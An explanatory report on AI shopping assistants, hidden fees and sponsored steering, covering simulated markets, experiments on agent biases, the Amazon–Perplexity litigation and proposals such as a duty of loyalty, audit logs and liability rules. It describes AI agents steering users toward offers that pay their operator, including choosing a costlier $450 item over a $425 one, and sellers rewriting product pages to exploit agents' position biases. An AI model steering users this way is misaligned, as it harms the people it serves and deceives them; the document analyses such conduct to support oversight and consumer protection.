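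## Studies of assistants that guard users against hidden charges

Auditors look for signs that an assistant works against its user, but an assistant could also catch hidden charges that an inattentive user would miss. Whether this saves people money depends on how well assistants catch these charges and how sellers respond.

### A tool that finds the cheaper copy

Huang and Xiao cite a randomised experiment by Lu, Markovits, Miller and Van Loo as evidence that such tools help individual shoppers. In it, 1,608 people bought gift cards in an online marketplace with $15 from the researchers. Some saw the full price from the start, while others saw mandatory fees added partway through the purchase, a practice known as drip pricing. Drip pricing raised the average price people paid for identical cards, and the increase levelled off at about 10%.

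A randomly chosen group of shoppers had an automated assistant that told them when the same card was available for less and linked to the cheaper offer. The assistant made overpayment 63% less common. With shoppers protected this well, a seller would have earned more by showing its full price from the start.

Gift cards suit this kind of tool unusually well because the cheapest of several identical cards is always the best choice. The calculation about sellers also covers only shoppers who have the tool, whereas a real seller would face some shoppers with one and some without.

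People who encountered fees late in a purchase trusted the marketplace less, even though outside sellers had set the fees, and the assistant reduced their trust somewhat further. A marketplace could therefore have reason to dislike such an assistant even if the marketplace took no share of the fees.

### What happens to people without an assistant

In the earlier flight example, 60% of travellers were naive and paid a $20 bag fee, which kept the fare down to $58. Suppose half of all travellers, naive and sophisticated alike, now get an assistant that cuts the trouble of avoiding the fee from $8 to $1. Only 30% of travellers still pay the fee, so the airline's revenue from it falls from $12 to $6 per passenger, and the fare rises to $64.

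| Traveller | Share of travellers | Cost before assistants | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, gets an assistant | 30% | $78 | $65 |
| Sophisticated, gets an assistant | 20% | $66 | $65 |
| Naive, no assistant | 30% | $78 | $84 |
| Sophisticated, no assistant | 20% | $66 | $72 |

Travellers as a group gain a little, because they waste less effort avoiding the fee. But everyone without an assistant loses $6, including people who had always packed light.

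The higher fare could also help an honest rival attract customers. Sophisticated travellers without an assistant now bear $72, so they would prefer a $70 fare with the bag included. If they all switched, the original airlines' fare would settle at $62.50, and a naive traveller without an assistant would pay $82.50. If she learned about the fee, she could pack light and bear $70.50, or pay the rival $70. The rival therefore has a reason to tell her that it didn't have before assistants arrived. The hidden fee would disappear if the rival reached everyone without an assistant, because nobody would be left to pay it. If it reached few of them, the rest would keep subsidising other people's fares.

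### A simulated car-rental market

Huang and Xiao tested this prediction in 30 simulated markets, each with 200 renters, using language models to play the renters, assistants and six competing sellers. The sellers charged about $70 a day for a rental that cost them $80, and made up the difference with two fees in a 20-clause agreement. One was a refuelling fee of up to $15, which an assistant could not prevent because the renter had to spend an hour going to the pump to avoid it. The other was a preselected add-on costing up to $12, which the renter or the assistant could cancel online before a deadline.

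Half the renters received an assistant. The advisory version summarised the terms and set reminders, and the executing version could also cancel the add-on after the renter approved its plan. A tenth of the renters never had the add-on.

The researchers ran each market for eight periods without assistants, then copied it and ran the copies for another 24. Only some of the copies had assistants. In some copies, sellers had to keep their existing terms, while in others they could change their rates and fees, hide the fees or make cancelling harder. All copies of a market had the same renters and random events, so the researchers could separate the effect of assistants from that of sellers' responses.

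| Renters | Sellers | Change in spending per day |
|---|---|---|
| With an executing assistant | Terms frozen | −$13.70 |
| With an executing assistant | Free to adapt | −$8.70 |
| Never had an assistant | Free to adapt | +$0.40 (from −$0.60 to +$1.30) |

Of the remaining $8.70, $5.00 came from lower rental bills and $3.70 from having a car at all. Simulated renters without an assistant sometimes went a day without booking a car and spent $120 on taxis instead. This happened more often when fees were higher, and assistants almost eliminated it.

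Sellers raised their daily rate by $4.40 and recovered about half of their lost fee revenue. But they also cut the fees, and among renters without an assistant, the share of rentals billed for the add-on fell by 30 percentage points. This probably explains why those renters lost so little. In the flight example, by contrast, the bag fee stays at $20 and only the fare changes.

Huang and Xiao had also built a simpler market in which everyone followed fixed rules, and it predicted that renters without an assistant would pay $3.60 more a day. The main simulation rules out an increase that large, but not a small one. Its first ten markets showed an increase of $1.71, give or take $1.61. The estimate moved close to zero only when the researchers added twenty more markets, as they had planned before running them.

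### Renters who read the small print

The simulated renters opened the terms on 82.5% of days, but in studies that track real online shoppers, between 0.1% and 1% open a licence agreement. Huang and Xiao had decided in advance that reading this often would fail their screening test, and both families of models failed it. The researchers went ahead under a fallback plan and restricted their conclusions to people who read the terms but don't act on them.

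The renters cancelled the add-on in time in only 36% of rentals on their own, compared with 93% with an assistant that advised them and 97% with one that acted for them. Reminders worked nearly as well as having the assistant act because these renters usually carried out a plan once they had approved it. A person who ignores reminders would need an assistant that can act.

It may also explain why sellers gave up their fees. In another version of the market, the researchers replaced the renters with simple programs that didn't read. Half the shops then obstructed cancellation, and renters without an assistant paid an estimated $5.60 more a day, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Real customers who never open the agreement may resemble these programs more than they resemble the original renters.

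Fees also depended on which language model played the sellers and what it was told. When Huang and Xiao switched to a different model, sellers charged no fees 87% of the time. In six markets, telling the sellers that pricing software would set their fees raised the fee-free share from 19% to 89%. The behavior of a few models can't show how rental companies would behave, so the reassuring result for people without assistants is much less certain than the saving for people who have them.

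When the fees disappeared from those six markets, the average saving from having an assistant fell from $10.40 to $5.10 a day, because renters without one no longer faced the fees either. An operator that charged for guarding users against hidden fees could therefore lose sales if it drove those fees out of the market.

### Better choices and higher prices

Assistants also change competition over prices that everyone can see. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, model a customer who checks sellers one at a time until she finds one that fits her needs. In the version where sellers choose their prices, she starts with the seller that has the highest value of

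$$VQ - P - \frac{c}{\pi}$$

where *V* is what a satisfactory product is worth to her, *Q* the chance that a product which passes her checks proves satisfactory, *P* the price, *c* the cost of a check and *π* the chance that the seller passes. If a suitable caterer is worth $1,000 to her, 90% of those that pass turn out well, the price is $600, a check costs $20 of her time and a quarter of caterers pass, the score is $900 − $600 − $80, or $220. An assistant that cut the cost of a check to $4 would raise it to $284.

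Lucier and colleagues find that cheaper checks leave customers at least as well off after sellers adjust their prices. They prove this only for markets where the sellers that customers still consider are all alike. More thorough checks can leave customers worse off. Suppose five caterers offer the right food on the right day, but only one can handle a guest's allergy. An assistant that discovers this before booking may prevent a ruined dinner, but it also leaves that caterer with no rival for this customer. If caterers expect to face fewer rivals, they can charge more, and in some markets the higher prices outweigh the better matches. The model leaves out assistants that serve someone other than the customer.

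Even an accurate shortlist can lead a user to choose badly. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) studies shoppers who give too much weight to whichever difference between two products stands out, whether in price or quality. Suppose a shopper values product A at $100, B at $78 and C at $40. A shop sells A for $50 and C for $25. A looks far better than C, so she buys A, which is worth $50 more to her than she paid.

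An assistant then finds B at another shop for $30, and the competition lowers A's price to $45. The assistant correctly lists A and B as her two best options. But A now costs 50% more than B and is only 28% better, so the price difference stands out and she buys B. This leaves her $48 ahead, $2 less than before, although buying A would have left her $55 ahead. Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. In their model, some shoppers lose in this way, while shoppers as a whole gain.

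An agent that chose for her would pick A and avoid the mistake. But because such an agent fully accounts for quality, makers of better products can sometimes raise their prices. Guo and colleagues find that the AI design a shopping platform prefers can leave shoppers better or worse off than without AI.

Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, examines prices that sellers disclose in full but make hard to calculate. Two simulated sellers offer subscriptions with a total price of

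$$s + T\,[\,b + m + r\max(u - f,\,0) - d\,]$$

where *s* is a setup charge, *T* the number of months, *b* the basic monthly fee, *m* a markup the seller chooses, *r* the charge for each unit of usage *u* above a free allowance *f*, and *d* a monthly credit that applies only if usage is high enough. For example, a $30 setup charge and 12 months at $20, with a $4 markup, 50 extra units at 10 cents each and a $3 credit, come to $342. Sellers could state these terms plainly, reorder them or express them in units that the buyer had to convert.

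A language model chose between the offers or bought nothing. It made the best choice 84% of the time with a calculator and 69% of the time with a verified total for each offer. Ning then worked out which markups and wordings would be profitable for sellers facing each kind of buyer. In the outcome least favourable to buyers, those with verified totals kept 53 units of benefit and those with the calculator kept 33. A buyer that makes fewer mistakes can still lose more if its mistakes occur at high markups, because sellers then have a reason to charge those markups.

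The reversal is fragile, because the advantage of verified totals ranged from −13 to +34 units when Ning resampled the scenarios and recalculated the sellers' strategies. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that an assistant's accuracy on a fixed set of offers predicts how much it will save people, but it is weak evidence that verified totals are better.

### Agents with biases of their own

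An assistant can also guard its user poorly because it has quirks that sellers can learn. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested shopping agents in a mock store that showed eight products in two rows, in random order. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

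All three models favoured products in the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 would have chosen from that row about 77% of the time if all eight products were equally good, and telling agents to ignore position did little to change this preference. The models were also less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored". A seller might therefore gain from paying for a high position but lose from having to disclose the payment.

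Sellers can also adapt their product pages. Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the shopping agents. One rewrite significantly increased the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the agent.

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a shopping platform and its sellers both learning to exploit such biases. The platform decided how much sellers' payments counted in its ranking, while the sellers decided how much to pay and how heavily to optimise their descriptions. The shopping agent followed a formula that Affonso had fitted to biases researchers had measured in real models.

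| Who learned to exploit the agent | Change in buyers' benefit |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Affonso calls the last result "vertical tacit collusion" because businesses at different levels of the market harm buyers together without any agreement. When the platform ranked products by quality, the best sellers had the most money to spend on persuasive descriptions, so those descriptions steered buyers toward good products. When it ranked by payment instead, weak sellers could buy the positions where persuasive descriptions worked best.

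In a further test, sellers' tactics still helped buyers when payments determined 67% of the ranking, but greatly harmed them when payments determined all of it. Affonso treats this as an abrupt change, but he tested no value between 67% and 100%, so it could be gradual.

Position bias alone accounted for about four fifths of the harm, so the result depends heavily on whether agents still have that bias. Allouah and colleagues found that newer models made fewer basic errors, and in Liu's tests of models released up to August 2026, moving a sponsored product to the top changed agents' choices only slightly. The danger is therefore probably smaller than Affonso's figures suggest, but a model update could increase it again. One update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

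### Sellers that shut assistants out

Sellers can thwart an assistant by keeping it from acting. In Huang and Xiao's rental market, sellers could require a phone call to cancel the add-on, set a test meant to block software, or send the customer through a confusing series of confirmations. Requiring a phone call reduced timely cancellation with an assistant to at most 13%, because the assistant could cancel only online. An assistant that could use a phone might do better.

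Nearly all of the simulated sellers disclosed both fees and left cancellation clear, which earned them a badge. Renters would pay about $6.50 more to rent from a seller with the badge. A company whose customers have fewer good alternatives would risk less by hiding fees or making cancellation unclear.

Amazon has tried to exclude outside assistants. It sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a product that threatened its advertising and upselling. Amazon has a lot to lose, because its sellers spend heavily on ads that shoppers may never see if an assistant shops for them.

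Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. In March 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon, but an appeals court overturned the order on August 4. The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) explains that Comet sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

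Amazon had also argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Experiments on shopping agents suggest that this can happen, but the court considered Amazon's evidence of harm to its own business weak. The court let its ruling stand on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Perplexity's victory was narrow, as the judges stressed that they were not creating a general law of AI agents and that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, a Meta assistant that can make purchases, on September 20. Users saw a pop-up saying that unauthorised agents violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against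 Perplexity that also relied on contract law. This approach could leave users worse off, since they are the ones who accepted the conditions.

Besides its commercial objections, Amazon told reporters that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant cannot see passwords. A store can reasonably want to know when software is using a customer's account, but an assistant that identifies itself is easy to block. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began because Comet did not send the signal that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant.

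Van Loo (2026) argues in *Consumer Agents* that businesses have long used lawsuits and technical barriers to stifle tools that help shoppers. But Walmart has partnered with OpenAI and Google so that people can buy its goods inside ChatGPT and Gemini, according to CMS's *AI shopping agents*. Amazon doesn't allow this, though its own "Buy for Me" feature buys products from other companies' websites.

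If stores can choose which assistants to let in, an assistant's operator will need to stay on good terms with the stores its users shop at. That could discourage the operator from exposing those stores' fees or cancelling their add-ons, even if it never takes a commission.

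## Design and liability rules tested against the evidence

Users can lose money through inattention at several points, and a rule that works at one of them may do nothing at another. The main proposals match the problems as follows:

| How the user loses money | Design rules | Legal rules |
|---|---|---|
| She forgets the assistant's own subscription | Reminders, automatic cancellation | Subscription laws such as ROSCA |
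| She misses that a recommendation is sponsored | Labels | Bans on deception |
| A payment changes the advice and leaves no sign | Separate ad systems, neutral comparisons, logs for auditors | Duty of loyalty, limits on commissions, liability for losses |
| A seller adds a charge after she has chosen | Full prices | A right for her assistant to cancel |

### Sponsorship labels

A label helps only if the user notices it and can work out how to respond. In Salvi and colleagues' book-buying experiment, a warning and labels cut sponsored choices by about 6 percentage points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Van Loo adds that disclosure sometimes makes people trust an adviser more, because they take it as a sign of honesty and don't realise the law required it.

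A more useful label would show which purchase earns the operator more. For an operator on a 4% commission, it might read, "We earn $16 if you buy this laptop and $12 if you buy the cheaper one." Investors in Greubel and colleagues' experiment never had that information. But even with this label, the user wouldn't know whether the extra $4 had changed the recommendation.

An operator could avoid sponsorship labels by selling influence over answers that name no brand, which leaves nothing obvious to mark as sponsored. Qiu and Mei give the example of a dominant treadmill manufacturer that pays for an assistant to suggest investing in a good treadmill. Labels also fail when an assistant shops alone, because no one sees them. *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that consumer law assumes a person is deliberating somewhere in the transaction.

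Labels are worth requiring because they are cheap to add and give auditors a list of paid placements to check, but they won't stop much steering by themselves.

### Keeping payments away from the answer

OpenAI already uses separate systems to write ChatGPT's answers and choose its ads. This separation seems to matter because, in the flight-booking experiments, a mild hint about sponsors swayed many recommendations. But staff could still train the answering model to produce more ad clicks.

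Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, would also bar the teams responsible for engagement figures from making decisions about training and evaluation. Independent reviewers would check the training against users' interests, and the company would record the reasons for its decisions so that outsiders could examine them.

Whether the developer has a conflict of interest depends largely on which figures it trains the assistant on. Lange sees no conflict in training on signs that the assistant helped the user. Satisfaction ratings are less reliable, and they create a conflict if the developer knows they are misleading but keeps using them because correcting them would reduce engagement. Training on retention or revenue is a conflict from the start. For a shopping assistant, the corresponding figures might be how often people return what they bought, how they rate the chat,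 and how much commission the assistant earns.

Lange doubts that separation can work as well for AI assistants as it does in finance. He argues that a financial adviser's commission is distinct from her advice, whereas an assistant's engagement figures are closely tied to what the developer trains it to do. This seems a bigger problem for engagement than for commissions, because a developer can leave commission data out of training.

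The easiest way around the rule is to sell influence at an earlier step. Qiu and Mei point out that a payment could affect which documents the assistant retrieves or which travel service it contacts. The answering model would then write an accurate summary of biased material. Users can still find a company that a search engine ranks low, but they won't be offered one that the assistant never contacts. Separation therefore has to cover the search as well as the writing of the answer.

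### Neutral comparisons and full prices

An assistant could, by default, show options in a plain table with the same facts about each. In Maier and colleagues' tests, asking for such a table and the cheapest acceptable flight cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1%. A default would extend this protection to people who wouldn't think to ask.

An operator could comply and still steer users by leaving out offers. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her AI agent finds it at $450 and at $425, but chooses the $450 offer because its company has a deal with that seller. A table without the $425 offer would look neutral. One remedy would be to require the assistant to show the cheapest matching offer it found, whether or not the seller pays, and to let auditors check the table against the search logs.

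For large purchases, users could also consult an independent benchmark, though a public one is harder to justify for smaller purchases such as headphones. Van Loo describes a mortgage calculator from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency. A borrower entered her credit score, loan amount and zip code, and saw the interest rates that similar people had obtained. The owners of private calculators at the time sold mortgages or earned commissions on them, so they had little interest in providing this information.

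An assistant should also include mandatory fees in its comparisons from the start, because StubHub's visitors spent 21% more when fees appeared only at checkout. To do this, it needs data from sellers. An Israeli law requires retail stores to publish their prices in a form that software can read, and Van Loo cites a study that found prices 4% to 5% lower within two years.

Sellers could respond by making a fee optional in name only, like a bag fee that nearly everyone on a two-week trip will pay. An assistant can handle this better than a fixed rule for websites, because it may know that the user is bringing a suitcase and can add the fee to every fare before ranking the fares.

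### Ending forgotten subscriptions

An operator knows when a subscriber last used its assistant, so it could send a reminder before each renewal or stop charging after a period of disuse. Einav and colleagues estimated that requiring subscribers to confirm their subscriptions every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue from inattention. Automatic pausing would also protect people who ignore reminders. If an operator paused a $20 monthly plan after two unused months, a forgetful user would lose $40 rather than the $240 she could pay before California's annual reminder arrived.

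The rule would need a careful definition of "use". Qiu and Mei note that assistants can run scheduled tasks without a prompt from the user. A weekly news summary that nobody opens could keep an abandoned account active, so only the user's own actions should count. An operator could also switch to annual plans, which have no monthly charge to pause. Regulators could close that gap by requiring a fresh confirmation before the second year.

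Some prices would rise. In the earlier example of ten subscribers, the monthly fee would go from $5 to $10 if nobody paid for forgotten months. Attentive users would lose their cross-subsidy, but they would pay only for their own use. People who like to keep a subscription in reserve would lose little if the operator saved their chats and restarted the plan when they came back.

### Records that auditors can check

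Logs make steering easier to detect, but they don't prevent it. Qiu and Mei argue that outsiders should be able to establish that a commercial intervention happened, estimate what it changed, and contest it. An operator could make that estimate possible by answering a random sample of questions twice, with and without the commercial information, and keeping both answers. An auditor would need thousands of pairs to detect a small change, but that would be a tiny sample for a company with a billion weekly users.

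The log would also need to record which offers the model found and what the operator stood to earn from each. An operator could still evade the paired comparison by building a preference into the model during training, so auditors would also need training records and older versions of the model. Real chats contain private information, so auditors should use their own test questions where they can.

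### What bans on deception already cover

The FTC has general power over unfair or deceptive practices, and its Endorsement Guides call for disclosure of any connection that could affect how much weight people give to a recommendation. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) think the guides should in theory apply to AI agents but are unsure whether or how regulators will enforce them.

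The FTC brought AI cases in 2024 over exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer". The agency could similarly test an operator's promise that its assistant's answers are independent. An operator that made this promise and then sold influence over the answers would have misled its users. Van Loo describes a similar lawsuit against Honey, a shopping app, which alleges that Honey promised to look for coupon codes but applied worse ones that earned it a kickback.

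Bans on deception are weaker against an operator that promises nothing. They may also encourage companies to make vaguer promises, since specific ones are easier to break. Genasci Smith and colleagues see a possible answer in the FTC's power over unfair practices. The agency has recently used this power against manipulative website design, and could also use it against agents that harm users by favouring their operators' products.

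### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty is a legal duty to act in the client's interest and to avoid or resolve conflicts of interest. It is the best known of the fiduciary duties, which trustees, lawyers and others owe to the people who depend on them. A human agent who bought the $450 item because of a side deal would have broken this duty.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty on the companies that build and run AI agents, since software has no legal personality and no money to pay a judgment. Their version has four parts:

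- Tell users about referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
- Don't steer users toward the company's own products or its partners' in ways that materially undermine their interests.
- Use data from a task only for that task, unless the user consents to more.
- Get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

The main advantage of such a duty is that the user doesn't have to show what the assistant would have recommended without the payment. Lange explains that a trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from breaks the duty even if the investment succeeds, because the wrong is deciding under a conflict of interest. A company must eliminate the conflict if it can, and otherwise keep it from affecting its judgment. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. For the $450 item, the company could end its deal with the seller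 or keep all information about the deal away from the system that chooses.

People may also assume they already have this protection. Van Loo cites an FTC survey from 1979 and 1980 in which 72% of home buyers wrongly believed that a broker working with the seller represented them. An assistant that talks like a helpful friend could easily cause the same mistake.

It is less clear whether the duty already exists, and establishing it probably requires a new statute. Lange argues that a company can take on the duty by designing an assistant that invites people to rely on it, regardless of the contract's terms. Genasci Smith and colleagues think that American courts are unlikely to impose it on AI companies without new legislation, because an agency relationship requires the client to have direct control over the agent's actions. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* reports that, under standard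 consumer terms for AI, companies generally don't accept such duties and leave much of the risk with users. Marks writes in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that an older proposal to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" influenced scholars but never took hold in law.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the duty only when an agent acts with authority delegated by the user, and they would start with sectors such as health care and finance. An operator could avoid such a law by having the assistant recommend a product and leaving the user to press "buy". Most of the experiments that found steering tested assistants that only gave advice, so a duty meant to stop steering should cover recommendations too.

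Companies may reply that their models are too complex for anyone to guarantee loyalty. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, answer that this would be an argument against releasing the agents, not against regulating them. Their answer goes too far if loyalty means never giving bad advice, because human advisers can't guarantee that either. But a court could still hold an operator responsible for knowing which sellers pay it and whether the model has that information, because the operator can know both without understanding every step of the model's reasoning.

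Lange also acknowledges objections to applying fiduciary duties to digital platforms in general: the conflict of interest is part of the business model, enforcement across millions of users is difficult, and the reassuring label "fiduciary" could displace stronger measures. He responds by limiting his account to assistants that people rely on over a long period and presenting it as an addition to regulation and competition policy.

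### Limits on commissions

Limiting commissions directly reduces the incentive to give biased advice. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, unequal payments bias the advice, so one option is to replace percentage commissions with flat fees. A fee of $14 for either of the two laptops in the sample label would remove the reason to favour the expensive one. The operator would still earn more if the user bought a laptop instead of keeping her old one, or bought from a shop that pays the fee instead of one that doesn't. A complete ban on commissions would remove those incentives too.

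American law already restricts such payments in some markets. Van Loo's examples include a 1974 law against unearned kickbacks in property sales, bans on kickbacks in the public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid, and limits in a few states on drug companies' gifts to doctors.

The obvious way to evade a limit on commissions is to give the payment another name. A seller could pay an operator for advertising, data or "technical integration" on the understanding that the operator would give the seller's products good placement. The law would need to cover any payment that depends on what users buy. An operator could also buy the seller and favour the seller's products, which no limit on commissions would prevent.

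### How large a penalty has to be

Liability would make operators pay for losses from undisclosed steering. Shahidi and colleagues describe the choice between negligence, under which a company pays only if it was at fault, and strict liability, under which it pays regardless. A user would have difficulty proving fault because the operator holds the evidence. A court could instead presume steering if an operator took an undisclosed payment and couldn't produce its logs.

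The European Union's new product liability directive is a partial model. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Courts can presume a defect if a company fails to disclose evidence as ordered. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it won't help someone whose only loss was paying too much.

To deter steering, the penalty *F* has to exceed the gain *G* divided by the chance of detection *p*:

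$$F > \frac{G}{p}$$

Suppose an operator secretly favours expensive products in a million purchases. Each one costs the user an extra $100 and earns the operator an extra $4, so users lose $100 million and the operator gains $4 million. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $80 million for the operator to expect a loss.

| What the operator pays if caught | Total | Average cost at a 5% chance of detection |
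|---|---|---|
| Its extra commissions | $4 million | $0.2 million |
| Compensation to the 10% of users who file a claim | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Compensation to every affected user | $100 million | $5 million |

Compensating every user is the only remedy that costs the operator more on average than its $4 million gain, because users lose 25 times as much as the operator earns. If the operator steered people toward its own products and kept $60 of every $100 they lost, it would gain $60 million. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $1.2 billion to outweigh that gain. If good logs and regular audits raised the chance of detection to 50%, the threshold would fall to $120 million, which a court is much more likely to impose.

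A capped fine can be too small to deter steering when detection is unlikely. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would let the European Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If a company had a 5% chance of being caught, the maximum fine would cost it 0.3% of its turnover on average. If steering raised its profits by more than that, the fine alone wouldn't deter it, though the risk to its reputation might add some deterrence.

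Lawsuits by individual users won't fill the gap either. Genasci Smith and colleagues expect that most victims won't notice the steering, and that those who do will have lost too little to sue. People do pursue small sums when the process is easy. Van Loo reports that card companies in North America handled about 109 million disputed charges in 2024, and that the average dispute is for under $100. But someone has to discover the steering first. A regulator could do that and then order automatic refunds, like those Amazon had to provide for Prime.

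### A right for users' assistants to cancel

An assistant can end unwanted subscriptions only if sellers accept its instructions. In Huang and Xiao's simulated market, most assistants failed to cancel when sellers required a phone call. A legal right to cancel through an assistant would require sellers to treat a cancellation from authorised software as if the customer had sent it.

Part of the legal basis for assistants to act on users' behalf already exists. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* cites a uniform American law on electronic transactions that recognises programs acting without a person reviewing each step. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* explains that in Europe an agent's click binds the user only if the agent has authority that others can rely on. These rules help settle whether an assistant's cancellation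 is legally valid, but they don't require a seller to let the assistant reach the cancellation page.

Sellers will object that they can't tell a customer's assistant from a thief. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose short-lived digital credentials that show who the user is, which company runs the agent and what it may do. A credential could let an assistant cancel one subscription and nothing else. That would answer sellers who raise the objection sincerely, but Van Loo suspects that many companies use security as a pretext, because they let in plenty of outside software while blocking tools that help people find better deals.

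Banking offers a precedent in a CFPB rule that requires banks to give the outside services a customer chooses secure access to her data. A seller could still resist a right to cancel by demanding a live video check or taking weeks to process each request, so the law would need a deadline. If the charges continued anyway, the user could dispute them through her card company. The right would not help her if the assistant's operator preferred not to upset the seller, which is one reason to combine it with a duty of loyalty.

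### The record in financial advice

Human financial advisers provide the best test of a duty of loyalty, because American law has applied it to some advisers and not to others. Much of the evidence concerns annuities, insurance contracts that people use to save for retirement. Insurers often pay brokers more for selling the expensive ones.

*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) found that sales of variable annuities, whose value depends on how investments perform, were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. In 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule that would have held brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement accounts. Sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%, although a court struck the rule down in 2018. Because the rule was national, there were no unaffected states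 to compare, so other changes in the market may explain part of the fall.

In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi avoided this problem by comparing states whose courts impose a fiduciary duty on brokers with states whose courts don't. They found that the duty raised investors' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, or $250 on savings of $100,000. The gain is modest in any one year, but retirement savings can stay invested for decades.

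Britain went further in 2013 and banned commissions on new investment advice to ordinary customers. A review by the consultancy Europe Economics found that advisers then sold fewer products that had paid high commissions. But more people went without advice. The *Financial Advice Market Review*, a 2016 report by the British government and its financial regulator, put the share of retail investment products sold without advice at about 40% in 2011–12 and about two thirds in 2014–15. The ban wasn't the only cause, because Britain raised the qualifications that advisers needed at the same time and online investing was growing.

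These results support a duty of loyalty for assistants that recommend financial products, where high fees are easy to identify and regulators already have experience. The case is weaker for laptops or hotels, because an expensive product may simply be better. Enforcement could be easier with AI in one respect, because one audit of a popular assistant covers the advice that millions of people receive, while brokers have to be examined separately by the thousands.

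### Free access and smaller operators

Companies can fairly argue that ads fund access for people who can't afford a subscription. But most of these rules wouldn't restrict labelled ads. If OpenAI is keeping its promise of answer independence, it earns nothing from selling influence over answers and would lose nothing if that were banned. The objection is stronger against limits on commissions, and strongest against the tax on advertising revenue discussed earlier, which would apply to useful and misleading ads alike. Even then, a free assistant saves the user money only if steering costs her less than a subscription would, and she can't compare the two while the steering is hidden.

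The other worry is that strict duties would reduce the supply of assistants, as Britain's ban on commissions may have done for financial advice. Once commissions disappeared, human advisers had to charge clients directly for hours of work, and many small savers wouldn't pay. An extra conversation with an AI assistant costs its operator very little, so the operator could serve the same people for a much lower fee.

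Compliance costs are a more serious problem for small operators. Suppose audits, logs and lawyers cost $5 million a year. That is half a cent per user for a company with a billion users, but $50 per user for one with 100,000. The rules could then protect the largest companies from competition, and some of those companies have the most conflicts of interest. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by waiving most of the record-keeping for operators that sell only subscriptions and take no third-party payments. These operators have little to gain from steering users, and the exemption would reward others for giving up payments from sellers. Exempt operators would still need to follow the rules on renewals.

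### Where the proposals stand

The EU's plan is the broadest. The European Commission announced its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on November 11 in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). The Act would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member country. The proposal also covers subscriptions and AI agents that act for people, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time.

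Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would apply to any business with an online interface, while a similar ban in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. The Commission could add newly discovered tricks to a list of banned designs without a new law. An assistant's slanted question might well count as manipulation, though a regulator would need logs to prove the slant.

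The proposal is narrower on personal targeting. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's preferred option had included a general ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on personalised ads does not contain it. That article protects children and restricts the use of sensitive data such as health information. An operator could apparently still aim ads at people who had told its assistant that they forget to pay bills, unless another part of the Act prevented it.

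*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect people well when they use AI agents. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but thinks it leaves too much of the work to users. The European Parliament and the member governments have not yet taken positions. The Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, so it is unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

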